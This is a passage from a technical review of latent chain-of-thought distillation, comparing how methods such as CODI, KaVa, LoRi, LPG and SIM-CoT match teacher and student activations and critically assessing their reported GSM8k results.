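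Shen and colleagues also suggest matching at the token that ends the reasoning, which might summarise the whole trace. *Right Makes Might* (2026) provides some evidence on how such positions differ by comparing the last-layer states of Qwen3-4B across ten solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. Pairs of correct solutions were more similar than other pairs at the token just before the model opens its final boxed answer. All pairs had a similarity close to 1 at the point where the model was about to write the digits. The paper attributes this mainly to correct solutions sharing the same answer, but shared formatting presumably contributes, since the other pairs converged too.

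The colon that CODI matches is closer to the second of these positions, so matching the top layer there may transfer little besides the answer and its format. It is unclear from the study whether the lower layers, which CODI also matches, keep more of the reasoning. Matching at an earlier position might transfer more, but the model would then have to process more tokens between that position and the answer, and the matching loss would not cover them.

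To avoid relying on any single position, Ning and colleagues averaged the teacher's states over all its reasoning tokens, averaged the student's over its latent tokens, and matched the two averages. They didn't have to delete the final step or remove negative answers. The method reached 42.6%, less than their version of CODI, and combining the two losses was also worse than CODI alone. One likely problem is that averaging discards most of the order, so a trace with 8 before 16 has much the same average as one with 16 before 8. *Sep-Latent* (2026) instead keeps a match at the answer and adds targets at the separators between steps.

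### Matching across different tokens

*CritiqueDriveVLM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies activation matching to a model that answers questions about driving scenes. Both teacher and student start from Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. The teacher first learns to reason in words through reinforcement learning, with a second model criticising its reasoning. The teacher's weights are then frozen. The student has no latent tokens. It receives the image and question, then answers straight away, so any extra reasoning has to happen within its ordinary layers.

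The matched positions are different tokens in the two models. The loss compares the teacher's state at the tag that closes its reasoning with the student's state at the tag that opens its answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = 1 - \frac{h_S \cdot h_T}{\lVert h_S\rVert_2\,\lVert h_T\rVert_2}.$$

Training adds half of this matching loss to the usual loss on the answer. Matching states at different tokens can create a conflict, because the teacher's next token is the tag that opens the answer, while the student's is the answer itself. In layers close to the output, a state that suits one prediction may be wrong for the other. CODI avoids this by matching states at the same token before the same answer. The teacher also generates its own reasoning, so states from a mistaken trace can become targets, whereas CODI uses traces from its dataset.

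| Model | Multiple-choice score | Tokens written | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 76.54% | 223 | 3,482 ms |
| Student | 68.59% | 29 | 416 ms |
| Fine-tuned model answering directly | 61.73% | 24 | 343 ms |

The student closes 46% of the gap between direct answers and the teacher, but it is unclear how much of this comes from matching. Liu and colleagues also report a score for the fine-tuned model with written reasoning, so that model may have learned to write reasoning and then had to answer without it. The student trained only on questions and answers, which could explain part of its advantage.

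### Distance and layers

Cosine similarity compares only direction. If the teacher's state is (4, 0, −2), a student state of (8, 0, −4) has a cosine loss of zero, even though the average absolute difference is 2. The difference in length matters little at the top layer, because the model normalises the state before predicting a token. It matters more at lower layers, because each layer adds its output to the current state, and the same addition changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's. A method that matches every layer, such as CODI, therefore has more reason to compare length too.

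Suppose 70% of the traces for similar questions lead to state $A$ at the matched position and 30% to state $B$, and the student can't tell which trace the teacher used. The student minimises squared error with a mixture of the two states, as in the example of the history and literature books, but it minimises absolute error by producing $A$ itself. Absolute error also gives less weight to the few coordinates with very large errors. These are reasonable arguments for CODI's use of absolute error, but Shen and colleagues published no comparison between distances, and *Sep-Latent* uses squared error.

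Ning and colleagues also tested which layers to match. They reasoned that the first layers interpret words, the last ones prepare the next word, and latent reasoning requires neither, so they matched only the middle 10 of Llama's 16 layers. Accuracy fell for both CODI and the averaged version. The drop isn't surprising for CODI, because at the colon both modes read the same ordinary token and predict the same answer, so the outer layers serve the same function in both.

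### The projection and the number of latent tokens

Removing the projection reduced accuracy by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Adding one to the CODI-style model in *OneSearch-V2* changed its result on clicked products from 22.69% to 22.70%, and on purchased products from 21.05% to 20.92%. The projection takes little enough compute to keep, but there's little evidence that it affects the results.

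Shen and colleagues used six latent tokens to match Coconut, then varied the number and found that accuracy peaked at six for both methods. They attribute this to the number of steps in a typical GSM8k problem. They argue that with fewer latent tokens the model can't represent all the steps, while extra tokens make training harder without helping on most problems. If the number of steps sets the peak, longer problems should need more latent tokens. But if the peak comes from the difficulty of training a long chain, it would stay near six and accuracy on longer problems would suffer. Training on sets of problems with different numbers of steps would show whether the peak moves.

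Ning and colleagues provide some evidence that six latent tokens is not a firm limit. They trained one model with six latent tokens and another with six plus one for each written step, up to ten, and added a small classifier that decides when to stop. The second model used 8.3 latent tokens on average and solved 51.40% of the problems, compared with 49.73% for the first. The difference is 22 problems in single runs, which is too small to show that more tokens are better, but there is no sign that using more than six does harm.

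They then trained the six-token model further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and favoured shorter reasoning. It then used 1.76 latent tokens on average and solved 50.11% of problems. The extra training used problems held back from the first stage, which may have helped maintain accuracy. Even so, a model that needs six latent tokens during distillation may need far fewer afterwards, and an average below two leaves little room for a separate token for each step.

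## What matching at one position can and cannot enforce

The matching loss compares hidden states only at the colon. It influences the latent tokens indirectly, because the colon's state depends on them through attention. Whether this makes the latent tokens hold the teacher's steps depends on how the written trace changes the teacher's state at the colon and on how many different sets of latent tokens could produce the same change.

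### The shift argument

Shen and colleagues extend the softmax-free sum given earlier to the whole hidden state at the colon:

$$h^{l}_{\text{CoT}} \approx h^{l}_{\text{no-CoT}} + f\big(W_V R\,(W_K R)^\top q\big).$$

Here $R$ contains the hidden states of the trace, $q$ is the query at the colon, $h^{l}_{\text{no-CoT}}$ is the state without the trace, and $f$ is the rest of the layer's processing. Shen and colleagues call the derivation in their appendix a formal proof.

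Shen and colleagues adapted this argument from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), who studied how a model learns a task from worked examples in its prompt in *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*. Those examples correspond to the trace here. Li and colleagues dropped the softmax to get what they call "relaxed linear attention for qualitative analysis", which is a weaker claim than a proof. *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision* (2024) splits attention in the same way. Shen and colleagues say that omitting the softmax doesn't affect the core conclusion, but it does affect part of it.

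With the softmax restored, a single head's output is the weighted average given earlier, $(1-w)\,a_{Q,P} + w\,a_R$. The trace's share of the attention is $w = \sum_{i \in R} e_i \big/ \sum_{i} e_i$, where $e_i = \exp(k_i^\top q/\sqrt{d_k})$ and the lower sum covers all positions so far. Subtracting $a_{Q,P}$ gives the displacement:

$$a - a_{Q,P} = w\,(a_R - a_{Q,P}).$$

The trace still shifts the head's output, but the size and direction of the shift now also depend on the question. Suppose the head would output (2, 0) from the question and prompt alone and (0, 8) from the trace alone. With a quarter of the attention on the trace, the output is (1.5, 2). With three quarters, it is (0.5, 6). The question's contribution shrinks as the trace's grows, whereas in the version without softmax the question's contribution stays the same however long the trace is.

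*From Compression to Expression* (2025) derives the same dilution for in-context learning, using a simplified attention layer that keeps the attention weights normalised. With $K$ examples in the prompt, the query's own contribution to the average output falls to $1/(K+1)$. A trace could have a similar effect. If a head spread its attention evenly over all tokens and the question and prompt took up 60 of them, a 20-token trace of equations would receive 25% of the attention and a 49-token trace in full sentences would receive 45%.

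The proof contains two further approximations. First, the function $f$ is nonlinear, so applying it to a sum doesn't generally give the sum of its separate results. Second, the weighted average is exact only for fixed queries, keys and values. The words "The answer is" come after the trace, so after the first layer the trace has changed their keys and values, as well as the query at the colon. The term $a_{Q,P}$ is then no longer what the head would output without the trace.

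The argument still shows that a trace displaces the state at the colon, and that a distance loss can train the student to reproduce the displaced state. But the algebra holds for any text before the colon, including a trace that merely repeats the answer, and even for vectors that correspond to no text. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, derived the same weighted average for prefix tuning, which adapts a frozen model by adding learned keys and values at every layer. A displacement alone is therefore not evidence that it encodes reasoning steps.

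### What a perfect match guarantees

If the student's top hidden state at the colon equals the teacher's, the two modes agree on the probability of every candidate for the first answer token. In the running example, this agreement covers the whole answer if the tokeniser treats 24 as one token.

Matching also passes on the teacher's mistakes. If the model in teacher mode adds 8 and 16 and predicts 26, the matching loss trains the student to predict 26 too. Only the student loss, which uses the correct answer from the dataset, pushes it back towards 24.

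The guarantee is weaker for longer answers. A match at every layer makes the colon's keys and values the same in both modes, so later answer tokens receive the same information from that position. But those tokens can also attend to the written trace in teacher mode and to the latent tokens in student mode, and the matching loss doesn't compare the resulting activations.

Matching every layer also constrains how the model reaches its prediction. If the states at the colon agree after layer 5 and after layer 6, layer 6 must have added the same vector in both modes. In a student that matched perfectly, every layer would therefore add the same vector at the colon as it does in the teacher. Individual attention heads could still contribute differently, because matching constrains only the sum of what each layer adds.

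Real students probably fall well short of this ideal. The GPT-2 student correctly answered 81.5% of its training problems, compared with 99.1% for a separate GPT-2 fine-tuned to write out its reasoning. For Llama, the figures were 95.0% and 98.9%. Shen and colleagues attribute the student's lower accuracy to the lack of exact targets for its latent tokens, which makes the training data harder to memorise.

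### What the match leaves free

Consider one head in student mode, with the same query and the same output from the question and prompt as before, and ignore the two marker tokens. If a share $w'$ of its attention goes to the latent tokens, its output equals the teacher's when

$$a_Z = a_{Q,P} + \frac{w}{w'}\,(a_R - a_{Q,P}),$$

where $a_Z$ is the weighted average of the latent tokens' values. In the numerical example, the teacher puts a quarter of its attention on the trace and outputs (1.5, 2). If the student puts half of its attention on latent tokens, their values must average (1, 4). With two latent tokens and equal attention on each, all of these pairs work:

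| First latent token | Second latent token | Average |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 8) | (1, 4) |
| (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| (−5, 1) | (7, 7) | (1, 4) |

The head's output doesn't show whether the tokens carry different information, as in the first pair, or are copies of each other, as in the second. Other values of $w'$ would allow more combinations.

Matching every layer considerably narrows what the latent tokens can contain. In GPT-2 Small, the comparison at the colon covers 9,216 numbers (12 layers of 768), while six latent tokens contain only 4,608. If the weights were fixed, that many conditions could leave few solutions or none. But training also changes the weights that produce and read the latent tokens, so these counts don't show that the match determines the tokens' contents.

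However many layers the loss covers, it can't enforce the order in which the cache stores the latent tokens, because attention sums values without regard to that order. Swapping the cached keys and values of two latent tokens at every layer, with their position information intact, leaves every later state unchanged, including the one at the colon. All 720 orderings of six latent tokens give the same matching loss and the same answer. So if 8 comes before 16, that order must come from how the model produces the latent tokens.

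The match also doesn't determine how the student obtains a value. In the running example, a student could have 16 available at the colon because it doubled 8, or because it doubled 3 and 5 separately and added 6 and 10, without using the 8. Both routes can produce the same state at the colon, so a perfect match is compatible with the third grade of inheritance as well as the fourth.

### Why steps might carry over anyway

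CODI's design gives reasons to expect that training will find some of the teacher's steps, even though the loss doesn't require them. These reasons are inferences, not experimental findings.

With the step 8+16=24 deleted, the teacher's lower-layer states at the colon may contain both 8 and 16. A student that matched them would need latent tokens that supply the same two numbers. A student that stored the sum, 24, and copied it at the colon could give the right answer, but its lower-layer states would differ from the teacher's, which would increase the matching loss.

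How much this matters depends on how much of the state the operands occupy. The loss averages over all coordinates, so if 8 and 16 affect only a small part of the state, leaving them out would add little to the student's loss.

The running example is also unusually favourable, because its last step uses both intermediate results. In the 600-employee example, the last step is 600−240=360, which uses only the 600 from the question and the 240 from the trace. The teacher's activations at the colon therefore need not encode the earlier results, 180 and 60. The student could calculate 240 as 40% of 600 without producing either. In problems like this one, the last intermediate result is the only one that matching the target encourages the student to encode.

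The shared weights provide another reason. The teacher loss trains the network to produce 8 after "3+5=" and 16 after "8×2=", and the same layers run at every latent token. Reusing this ability may be easier to learn than a separate method for the student. The large drop in accuracy when the student didn't learn to write reasoning fits this explanation. But without the matching loss, the network wrote good reasoning and still did poorly with latent tokens, so it doesn't reuse the ability automatically.

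These considerations suggest that the operands of the deleted step are available at the colon and, more weakly, that earlier results are too. None of them requires one latent token per step or makes each result depend on the one before.

### What one hidden state from a reasoning trace contains

Experiments on ordinary models give some idea of how much a single target state could transfer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the GSM8K test problems, once with written reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then replaced the hidden state at the last position of the direct-answer prompt with the hidden state from one reasoning token, taken at the same layer. The model continued from there without access to the written trace.

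Llama solved 8.7% of problems directly and 84.6% with written reasoning. At least one replacement led to the correct answer for 99.5% of problems with Llama and 99.7% with Qwen. This is an easy standard to meet because every reasoning token was tried at about half the layers, which would give about 2,700 attempts at one problem for a 170-token trace. The average success rate better reflects a typical state. For Llama, it was 19.6% in the early layers, 31.4% in the middle layers and 30.0% in the late layers.

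As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took replacements that had worked and substituted random vectors of the same length. The model still answered correctly in 20.7% of cases. Most of the effect therefore depends on what the state contains, but some comes from disturbing the direct run.

The text the model wrote after a replacement is more relevant to CODI. States from the first quarter of the trace succeeded 33.6% of the time, and those from the last quarter 22.0%. Early states more often led the model to write out full reasoning, and these attempts were correct 67.1% of the time. Late states more often led to a bare answer, and for the last quarter only 15.3% of bare answers were correct. States at the results of calculations, such as the 16 in 8×2=16, succeeded 19.2% of the time, and states at verbs 41.8%. A state can therefore lead to the right answer by starting a new chain of reasoning,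 without containing the results of the old one.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended this work to 25 tasks with 9,120 questions. They sorted the reasoning states for each question by whether inserting them led to the correct answer, and averaged each group to get a recovering mean $c^+$ and a failed mean $c^-$. They combined the two into a direction for that question,

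$$d \propto c^{+} - 0.5\,c^{-},$$

and rotated the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt to point along it, keeping the state's length unchanged. They did this once, at a single late layer, before the model wrote anything.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Rotation towards the recovering mean | 80% | 82% |
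| Rotation towards the combined direction | 85% | 86% |
| Rotation towards the failed mean | 9% | 16% |
| Rotation towards the task's average direction | 46% | 50% |

With the combined direction, the models wrote an average of 19 tokens, compared with 197 for Llama and 245 for Qwen when they reasoned in words. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that written reasoning isn't the shortest route to this accuracy. But constructing the direction requires writing the full trace, testing its states one by one and checking the results against the correct answer. On a yes-or-no question, this procedure could select states that favour the correct option. The 85% therefore shows what a well-chosen state can make the model do, and can't be fairly compared with the 69%.

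Guessing an option can't explain the results on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. Llama's accuracy rose from 9% to 86%, about the same as with written reasoning. But the model wrote 39 tokens on average, usually short calculations such as "$21 + $50 = $71". As in the earlier study, the state seems to set off a computation that the model then does in words. After CODI's colon, the model must give the answer immediately, so any earlier steps have to happen in the latent tokens or within the layers.

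The experiments also show why a small matching loss may be misleading. For Llama, a question's recovering and failed means were only about 27 degrees apart on average, closer than the recovering means of two different questions from the same task. Yet rotating towards the recovering mean gave 80% accuracy, and rotating towards the failed mean gave 9%. A student's state could also be close to its target and still miss the part that determines the answer. Length mattered much less, since accuracy stayed between 83% and 87% when the combined direction was inserted at half to four times its original length. CODI's absolute difference penalises errors in length as well as direction, so in the upper layers some of its loss may come from length errors that have little effect on the answer.

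The useful direction was also mostly specific to the question. On GSM8K, the task's average direction raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 32%, while each question's own direction raised it to 86%. A student that learned only a general shift towards "having reasoned" would probably gain little. Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried to predict each question's direction from the state of the direct-answer prompt, but accuracy was no better than with direct answering. This was only a first attempt, but it suggests that the student needs more computation, which latent tokens could provide, to get from the question to a useful target state.

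## Matching activations along the whole trace

CODI gives its latent tokens no targets of their own, although the teacher has a hidden state, a key and a value at every token of its reasoning. These are hard to use as targets because the reasoning trace is longer than the latent sequence. For a trace of average length, each of six latent tokens would have to cover about three trace tokens if the reasoning is written as equations, or eight if it is written as sentences, and the data doesn't specify which trace tokens each latent token should match.

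To deal with this, some later methods select a few of the teacher's activations or compare summary statistics of the two sequences. Others match only at the boundaries between stages, learn a flexible pairing, or train each latent token to yield the text of one step. Most also keep a comparison just before the answer, so the main question is what the additional targets contribute.

### Selecting keys and values

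Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues (2025), in *KAVA*, shorten the teacher's key-value cache until it has one entry per latent token, then train the student's cache to match it. Their method, KaVa, scores every trace token $i$ separately for each layer and attention head:

$$S_i = \lambda I_i + (1-\lambda) R_i, \qquad I_i = \frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{j=1}^{N_A} A_{ji}, \qquad R_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\Big(-\frac{1}{N_C}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(k_i, k_j)\Big).$$

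Here $N_A$ and $N_C$ are the numbers of answer and trace tokens, $k_i$ is the key of trace token $i$, and $A_{ji}$ is the share of answer token $j$'s attention to the trace that goes to token $i$. The importance $I_i$ is high for tokens the answer relies on. Kuzina and colleagues call $R_i$ redundancy, but their pseudocode puts a minus sign before the similarity, so $R_i$ is higher for keys that differ from the rest. They set $\lambda$ to 0.1 in almost all runs.

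In an invented example, one head has to reduce four tokens of the trace "3+5=8, 8×2=16" to two. The two 8s have identical keys, and all other pairs of keys are at right angles.

| Token | Importance | Diversity | Score at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 8 | 0.60 | 0.219 | 0.257 |
| Second 8 | 0.30 | 0.219 | 0.227 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.281 | 0.261 |
| Comma | 0.02 | 0.281 | 0.255 |

Scoring by attention alone would keep both 8s, and scoring by diversity alone would keep the 16 and the comma. The combined score keeps the 16 and one 8. A weight of 0.1 on attention is enough to change the result because the diversity scores are fairly close together. They come from a softmax over cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1.

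Let $\tilde K_T$ and $\tilde V_T$ be the selected keys and values, $K_S$ and $V_S$ those of the $M$ latent tokens, and $\mathrm{sg}$ the stop-gradient. The loss covers every layer and head:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KV}} = \frac{1}{2M}\Big(\lVert \mathrm{sg}[\tilde K_T] - K_S\rVert_p^p + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[\tilde V_T] - V_S\rVert_p^p\Big).$$

The loss is an absolute difference when $p=1$ and a squared difference when $p=2$. KaVa adds it to CODI's three losses. The selection happens only in training, when the answer is available, and reuses attention scores from the teacher pass.

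Scoring importance from the answer tokens brings back some of the bias of answer-position matching. In the 600-employee problem, the answer tokens will probably attend more to the 240 than to the 180 and 60. The diversity term may still keep those two, but it may also keep an unusual punctuation mark for the same reason.

Selecting separately for each head also means that a latent token no longer corresponds to a particular word. The target for one latent token might combine the key of an 8 from one head with the key of an equals sign from another. No single teacher hidden state corresponds to that mixture, so KaVa matches keys and values instead of hidden states.

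Equation traces, though, are on average shorter than KaVa's 24 latent tokens, and Kuzina and colleagues say that usually nothing is removed from the teacher's cache. Training then comes close to copying the trace token by token. When they projected the latent tokens onto the vocabulary, models trained on equations often reproduced the teacher's written steps, while models trained on sentences produced little readable text. They suggest that the mixing of words across heads causes the difference.

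As with matching at the colon, even a perfect match would leave open whether the student used the 8 to compute the 16.

### Updating the latent tokens in parallel

Producing 24 latent tokens one after another would be slow, so KaVa borrows a parallel procedure called PCCoT from Wu, Teng and Tu (2025). All latent tokens start from an initial guess, and each pass through the model updates them together:

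$$z_k^{(t+1)} = F\big(Q, z_1^{(t)}, \dots, z_{k-1}^{(t)}\big),$$

where $Q$ is the question and $F$ is a pass through the model followed by the projection. The first latent token depends only on the question, so it is final after one update. The second is final after two updates, and so on. With as many updates as latent tokens, the result is the same as CODI's sequential loop. With no updates, the latent tokens act as pause tokens.

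KaVa makes three updates. When trained on equations, the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 9.5 passes per test problem with KaVa, including the answer, compared with 14.4 with CODI. Saving passes this way reduces depth, because a result can go through the feedback loop at most three times before the answer, however many latent tokens there are, whereas six sequential tokens allow six. Three may be plenty for school problems, where a single pass can perhaps complete more than one step, but a long chain of dependent steps could need more. Kuzina and colleagues found that with 12 or 24 latent tokens, accuracy fell once the number of updates passed a certain point, so the additional depth is evidently hard to train.

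PCCoT on its own matches activations only before the answer, so it is the closest comparison for judging KaVa's cache targets. All figures below are accuracy on GSM8k.

| Model and training traces | KaVa | PCCoT | CODI | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, equations | 46.9% | 20.5% | 37.5% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, sentences | 44.4% | 19.1% | 20.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, equations | 56.5% | 53.4% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
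| Llama 3.2 1B, sentences | 55.7% | 50.7% | 49.7% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, equations | 65.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, sentences | 60.0% | 47.6% | 55.9% | 68.4% |

KaVa's most striking result is with Qwen and sentences, where it scored 44.4% against CODI's 20.2%. But Qwen trained to answer directly scored 31.5%, so CODI did worse in this run than no reasoning. For models that earlier papers had not covered, Kuzina and colleagues gave the baselines the Llama 1B settings and tuned only the learning rate, whereas for KaVa they also tuned the weight, distance and normalisation of the cache loss. Some of the 24-point gap therefore probably comes from a badly tuned baseline. The Llama 1B results are more trustworthy because the baseline figures come from the original papers. In those results, the cache targets added about three points over PCCoT with equations and five with sentences.

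On Llama 1B with equations, removing either the answer-position match or the projection lowered accuracy to 52–53%. PCCoT, which has the answer-position match but no cache targets, scored 53.4%. Each kind of matching therefore gives about the same accuracy alone, and using both adds three or four points.

Keeping the final step in the teacher's trace lowered KaVa's score by 5.3 points and PCCoT's by 6.2, and PCCoT's score had a standard error of 2.9. These results don't support Kuzina and colleagues' further claim that cache matching compensates for the answer position being less informative when that step is kept.

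### Comparing whole trajectories by their statistics

LoRi, the method of Solgi and colleagues, avoids pairing tokens altogether. At each trace token the teacher has an $L \times d$ matrix of hidden states, one row per layer. LoRi finds the main directions in which these matrices vary across layers and across coordinates, and collects them in two fixed matrices $U_L$ and $U_H$. It compresses each token's states $X_n$ to $U_L^\top X_n U_H$ and writes the result as one vector $g_n$. For Llama 3.2 1B this reduces 32,768 numbers per token to 2,048. The loss compares the average and the second moments of the two sequences:

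$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n, \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n g_n^\top,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trace}} = \omega_C\lVert C_S - C_T\rVert_F^2 + \omega_\mu\lVert \mu_S - \mu_T\rVert_2^2 .$$

The subscripts $S$ and $T$ stand for student and teacher, and $\omega_C$ and $\omega_\mu$ are weights. The first norm sums squared differences over the matrix entries. The sequences can have different lengths because both statistics are averages. A second loss compares compressed hidden states at the answer position.

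Like the averages that Ning and colleagues matched, these statistics fail to capture order, because summing the same vectors in a different sequence gives the same $\mu$ and $C$.

The statistics also don't require one latent token per step. Suppose the teacher's vectors for three steps are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Three latent tokens at (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) have the same mean and second moments, although each blends all three steps. With LoRi's default of five latent tokens, $C_S$ has rank at most five. If the teacher's trace spans more than five independent directions, the student can reproduce only part of its structure.

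Solgi and colleagues justify the compression by showing that hidden states from a trace lie close to a low-dimensional space. They stacked Llama 3.2 1B's states from all layers and tokens of one problem and found the variation concentrated in relatively few of the 2,048 dimensions. Some of this concentration is unavoidable, because a 20-token trace in a 16-layer model produces only about 320 vectors, which can span at most about 320 dimensions.

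LoRi still scored well on GSM8k without deleting the final step. It reached 50.0% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 54.9% on Llama 1B, 70.0% on Llama 3B and 79.3% on Llama 8B. It scored higher than KaVa on Qwen and Llama 3B but lower on Llama 1B. On Llama 8B, it also scored higher than the model fine-tuned to reason in words, which reached 76.6%.

Two features of the experiments make these results hard to interpret. The first is how the student was trained. Solgi and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on all of GSM8k-Aug, froze it, and trained the student for one pass over 128 problems, which took about a minute of GPU time. They state that the student started from the same base model as the teacher. Yet the Llama 1B student solved 58.1% of GSM8k when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 58.4% for the fine-tuned teacher and 34.8% for the original model. It is hard to believe that 128 problems produced that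 improvement, so the student may have started from the fine-tuned weights. If so, LoRi shows that a model already good at this kind of written reasoning can learn to do it in latent tokens with very little training.

The comparison on GSM8K-Hard, which puts larger numbers into GSM8K problems, has a different weakness because the written-reasoning baselines also differ. Llama 3B scored 21.9% with LoRi, against KaVa's published 15.2%, but written reasoning also scored much higher in LoRi's tests than in KaVa's, 32.5% against 21.6%. Each latent method reached about the same fraction of its own written baseline, 67% for LoRi and 70% for KaVa.

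### Matching at the boundaries between stages

If a trace always has the same stages, their boundaries provide a natural pairing. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) uses this pairing in a safety guardrail, a model that checks whether a conversation breaks any rules on a list. The rules come with each request, so the model has to reason about them afresh. The teacher first analyses the user's intent, then the relevant rules, and then gives a verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". The student replaces the first stage with four latent tokens and the second with six, and writes only the verdict.

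The last latent token of each stage has a target, the teacher's top-layer hidden state at the tag that closes the stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stage}} = \sum_{k=1}^{2} \frac{\mathrm{SmoothL1}\big(z^{(k)}_{\text{last}},\, h_T[b_k]\big)}{\sigma(h_T[b_k])},$$

where $b_k$ is the position of the tag and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the teacher's vector. The other latent tokens are free, so the student can organise its work within a stage as it likes. Training also includes a CODI-style match at the start of the verdict and a loss for reconstructing a short summary of each stage from its latent tokens.

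The student scored 72.2% on rule-checking problems that the researchers made harder by shuffling the rules and sometimes removing the rule that a conversation broke. The same model without latent tokens scored 68.1%, and explicit reasoning scored about 73.1% but took almost five times as long. The ten latent tokens recovered about four of the five points that explicit reasoning added.

Most of the supervision still seems to come from the verdict position. On another test set, removing the match there lowered performance by nearly 20 points, the largest drop from any single change. Li and colleagues describe the stage targets as complementary and give them a tenth of the weight. However, a verdict is unusually well suited to matching at the answer position, because its first word already separates safe from unsafe.

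In LoRi, the benefit of matching activations at the answer position seems to depend on the model. Removing that match lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 39.8% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 54.9% to 52.8% for Llama 1B, but raised it from 70.0% to 71.3% for Llama 3B. Matching along the whole trace may be able to replace answer-position matching in larger models, although one small increase is weak evidence.

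### Training each latent token to yield its step

SIM-CoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, compares no activations along the trace. It adds a second language model, the decoder, which receives latent token $z_k$ and has to write step $k$ of the reasoning. The loss is the usual one for predicting text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t} \log P_{\text{dec}}\big(y_{k,t} \mid z_k,\, y_{k,<t}\big),$$

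where $y_{k,t}$ is token $t$ of step $k$. The gradient passes through the decoder into $z_k$ and from there into the main model. Inference doesn't need the decoder, so the student runs as fast as before.

This is the strictest pairing of the methods described here, because it fixes which latent token belongs to which step. In the running example, the decoder must write 3+5=8 from $z_1$ and 8×2=16 from $z_2$. The first latent, $z_1$, has to supply the two operands and the plus sign, but not the 8. When the decoder predicts the 8 in training, it already has the correct "3+5=" as input and can do the addition itself. The second latent, $z_2$, does have to supply the 8, because the decoder must begin the second step with it. But the model may compute that 8 from the question instead of taking it from $z_1$.

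Wei and colleagues added their step loss to both Coconut and CODI. For CODI, they present the loss as an improvement on "trajectory-level" supervision, although CODI matches only one position. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) later reran both versions in *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, giving a second estimate of the gain on GSM8k.

| Model | CODI | CODI with step loss | Gain in points | Gain when Li and colleagues reran it |
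|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.7% | 56.1% | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.8% | 62.3% | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.1% | 64.1% | 3.0 | not tested |

The introduction of *SIM-CoT* claims a gain of 4.3 points over CODI on GPT-2, but the results table shows a gain of 0.6 points, or about eight problems out of 1,319. On the three other arithmetic test sets, the average gain over CODI was 0.3 points. The same table lists 4.3 points as Coconut's average gain on those three sets.

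The gains show no clear trend with model size, and the baselines vary by as much as the gains. The large gain for Llama 3B in the rerun comes mostly from a lower CODI score, 54.3% instead of 60.8%. For Llama 1B, using CODI's published accuracy of 55.6% as the baseline would reduce the 3.4-point gain to half a point.

The step loss helped Coconut much more, raising GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8% and Llama 1B from 33.2% to 42.2%. Unlike CODI, Coconut doesn't match activations at the answer position or keep a loss on written reasoning throughout training. Those two parts of CODI may already provide much of what the step loss would add.

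### Latent tokens that become alike

Wei and colleagues developed their method after seeing Coconut fail as they added latent tokens. Accuracy generally improved from one latent token to four, then dropped to 12.5% with five. In the failed model, the latent tokens had moved closer to each other and further from the centre of the vocabulary embeddings. Projecting them onto the vocabulary gave mostly numbers, and operators such as plus and minus had almost disappeared. With the step loss, training remained stable at the largest setting they tried, eight latent steps of two tokens each.

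They attribute the collapse to a lack of supervision for individual steps. The success of the step loss supports this, but the similarity could also be a symptom of training that failed for another reason. The method that collapsed was Coconut, so the analysis doesn't show that the same thing happens with answer-position matching.

Li and colleagues tested that directly by measuring the cosine similarity between all pairs of CODI's six latent tokens on 100 GSM8k problems, using GPT-2. The tokens fell into two alternating groups. Similarity averaged 0.69 among the first, third and fifth tokens and 0.80 among the second, fourth and sixth, but only 0.25 between the groups. SIM-CoT showed a different pattern, averaging 0.81 among its last three tokens and 0.59 among its first three. Its last tokens are more similar because 99% of the training problems have fewer than six steps, so those tokens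 often have no step to learn.

They call CODI's pattern a degenerate solution, in which each latent token merely differs from the one before it. But the positions could instead be alternating between storing numbers and preparing the next calculation. Cywinski and colleagues found two intermediate results in the third and fifth latent vectors of a Llama model, which would fit this explanation. High similarity also doesn't prove that two vectors carry the same information. A cosine of 0.80 is an angle of 37 degrees, and in Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiments, directions only 27 degrees apart led to very different accuracy.

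In one worked example, CODI does appear to lose information. A brooch costs $500 for material and $800 for labour, plus 10% of the total for insurance, so the steps are 500+800=1300, 1300×0.1=130 and 1300+130=1430. The top candidate at all three of CODI's even-numbered latent tokens was 130, and 1300 was not among the leading candidates at any position. CODI answered 1330. SIM-CoT gave the same wrong answer even though 1300 was the top candidate at its last three positions, so having that intermediate result available was not enough to produce the correct answer.

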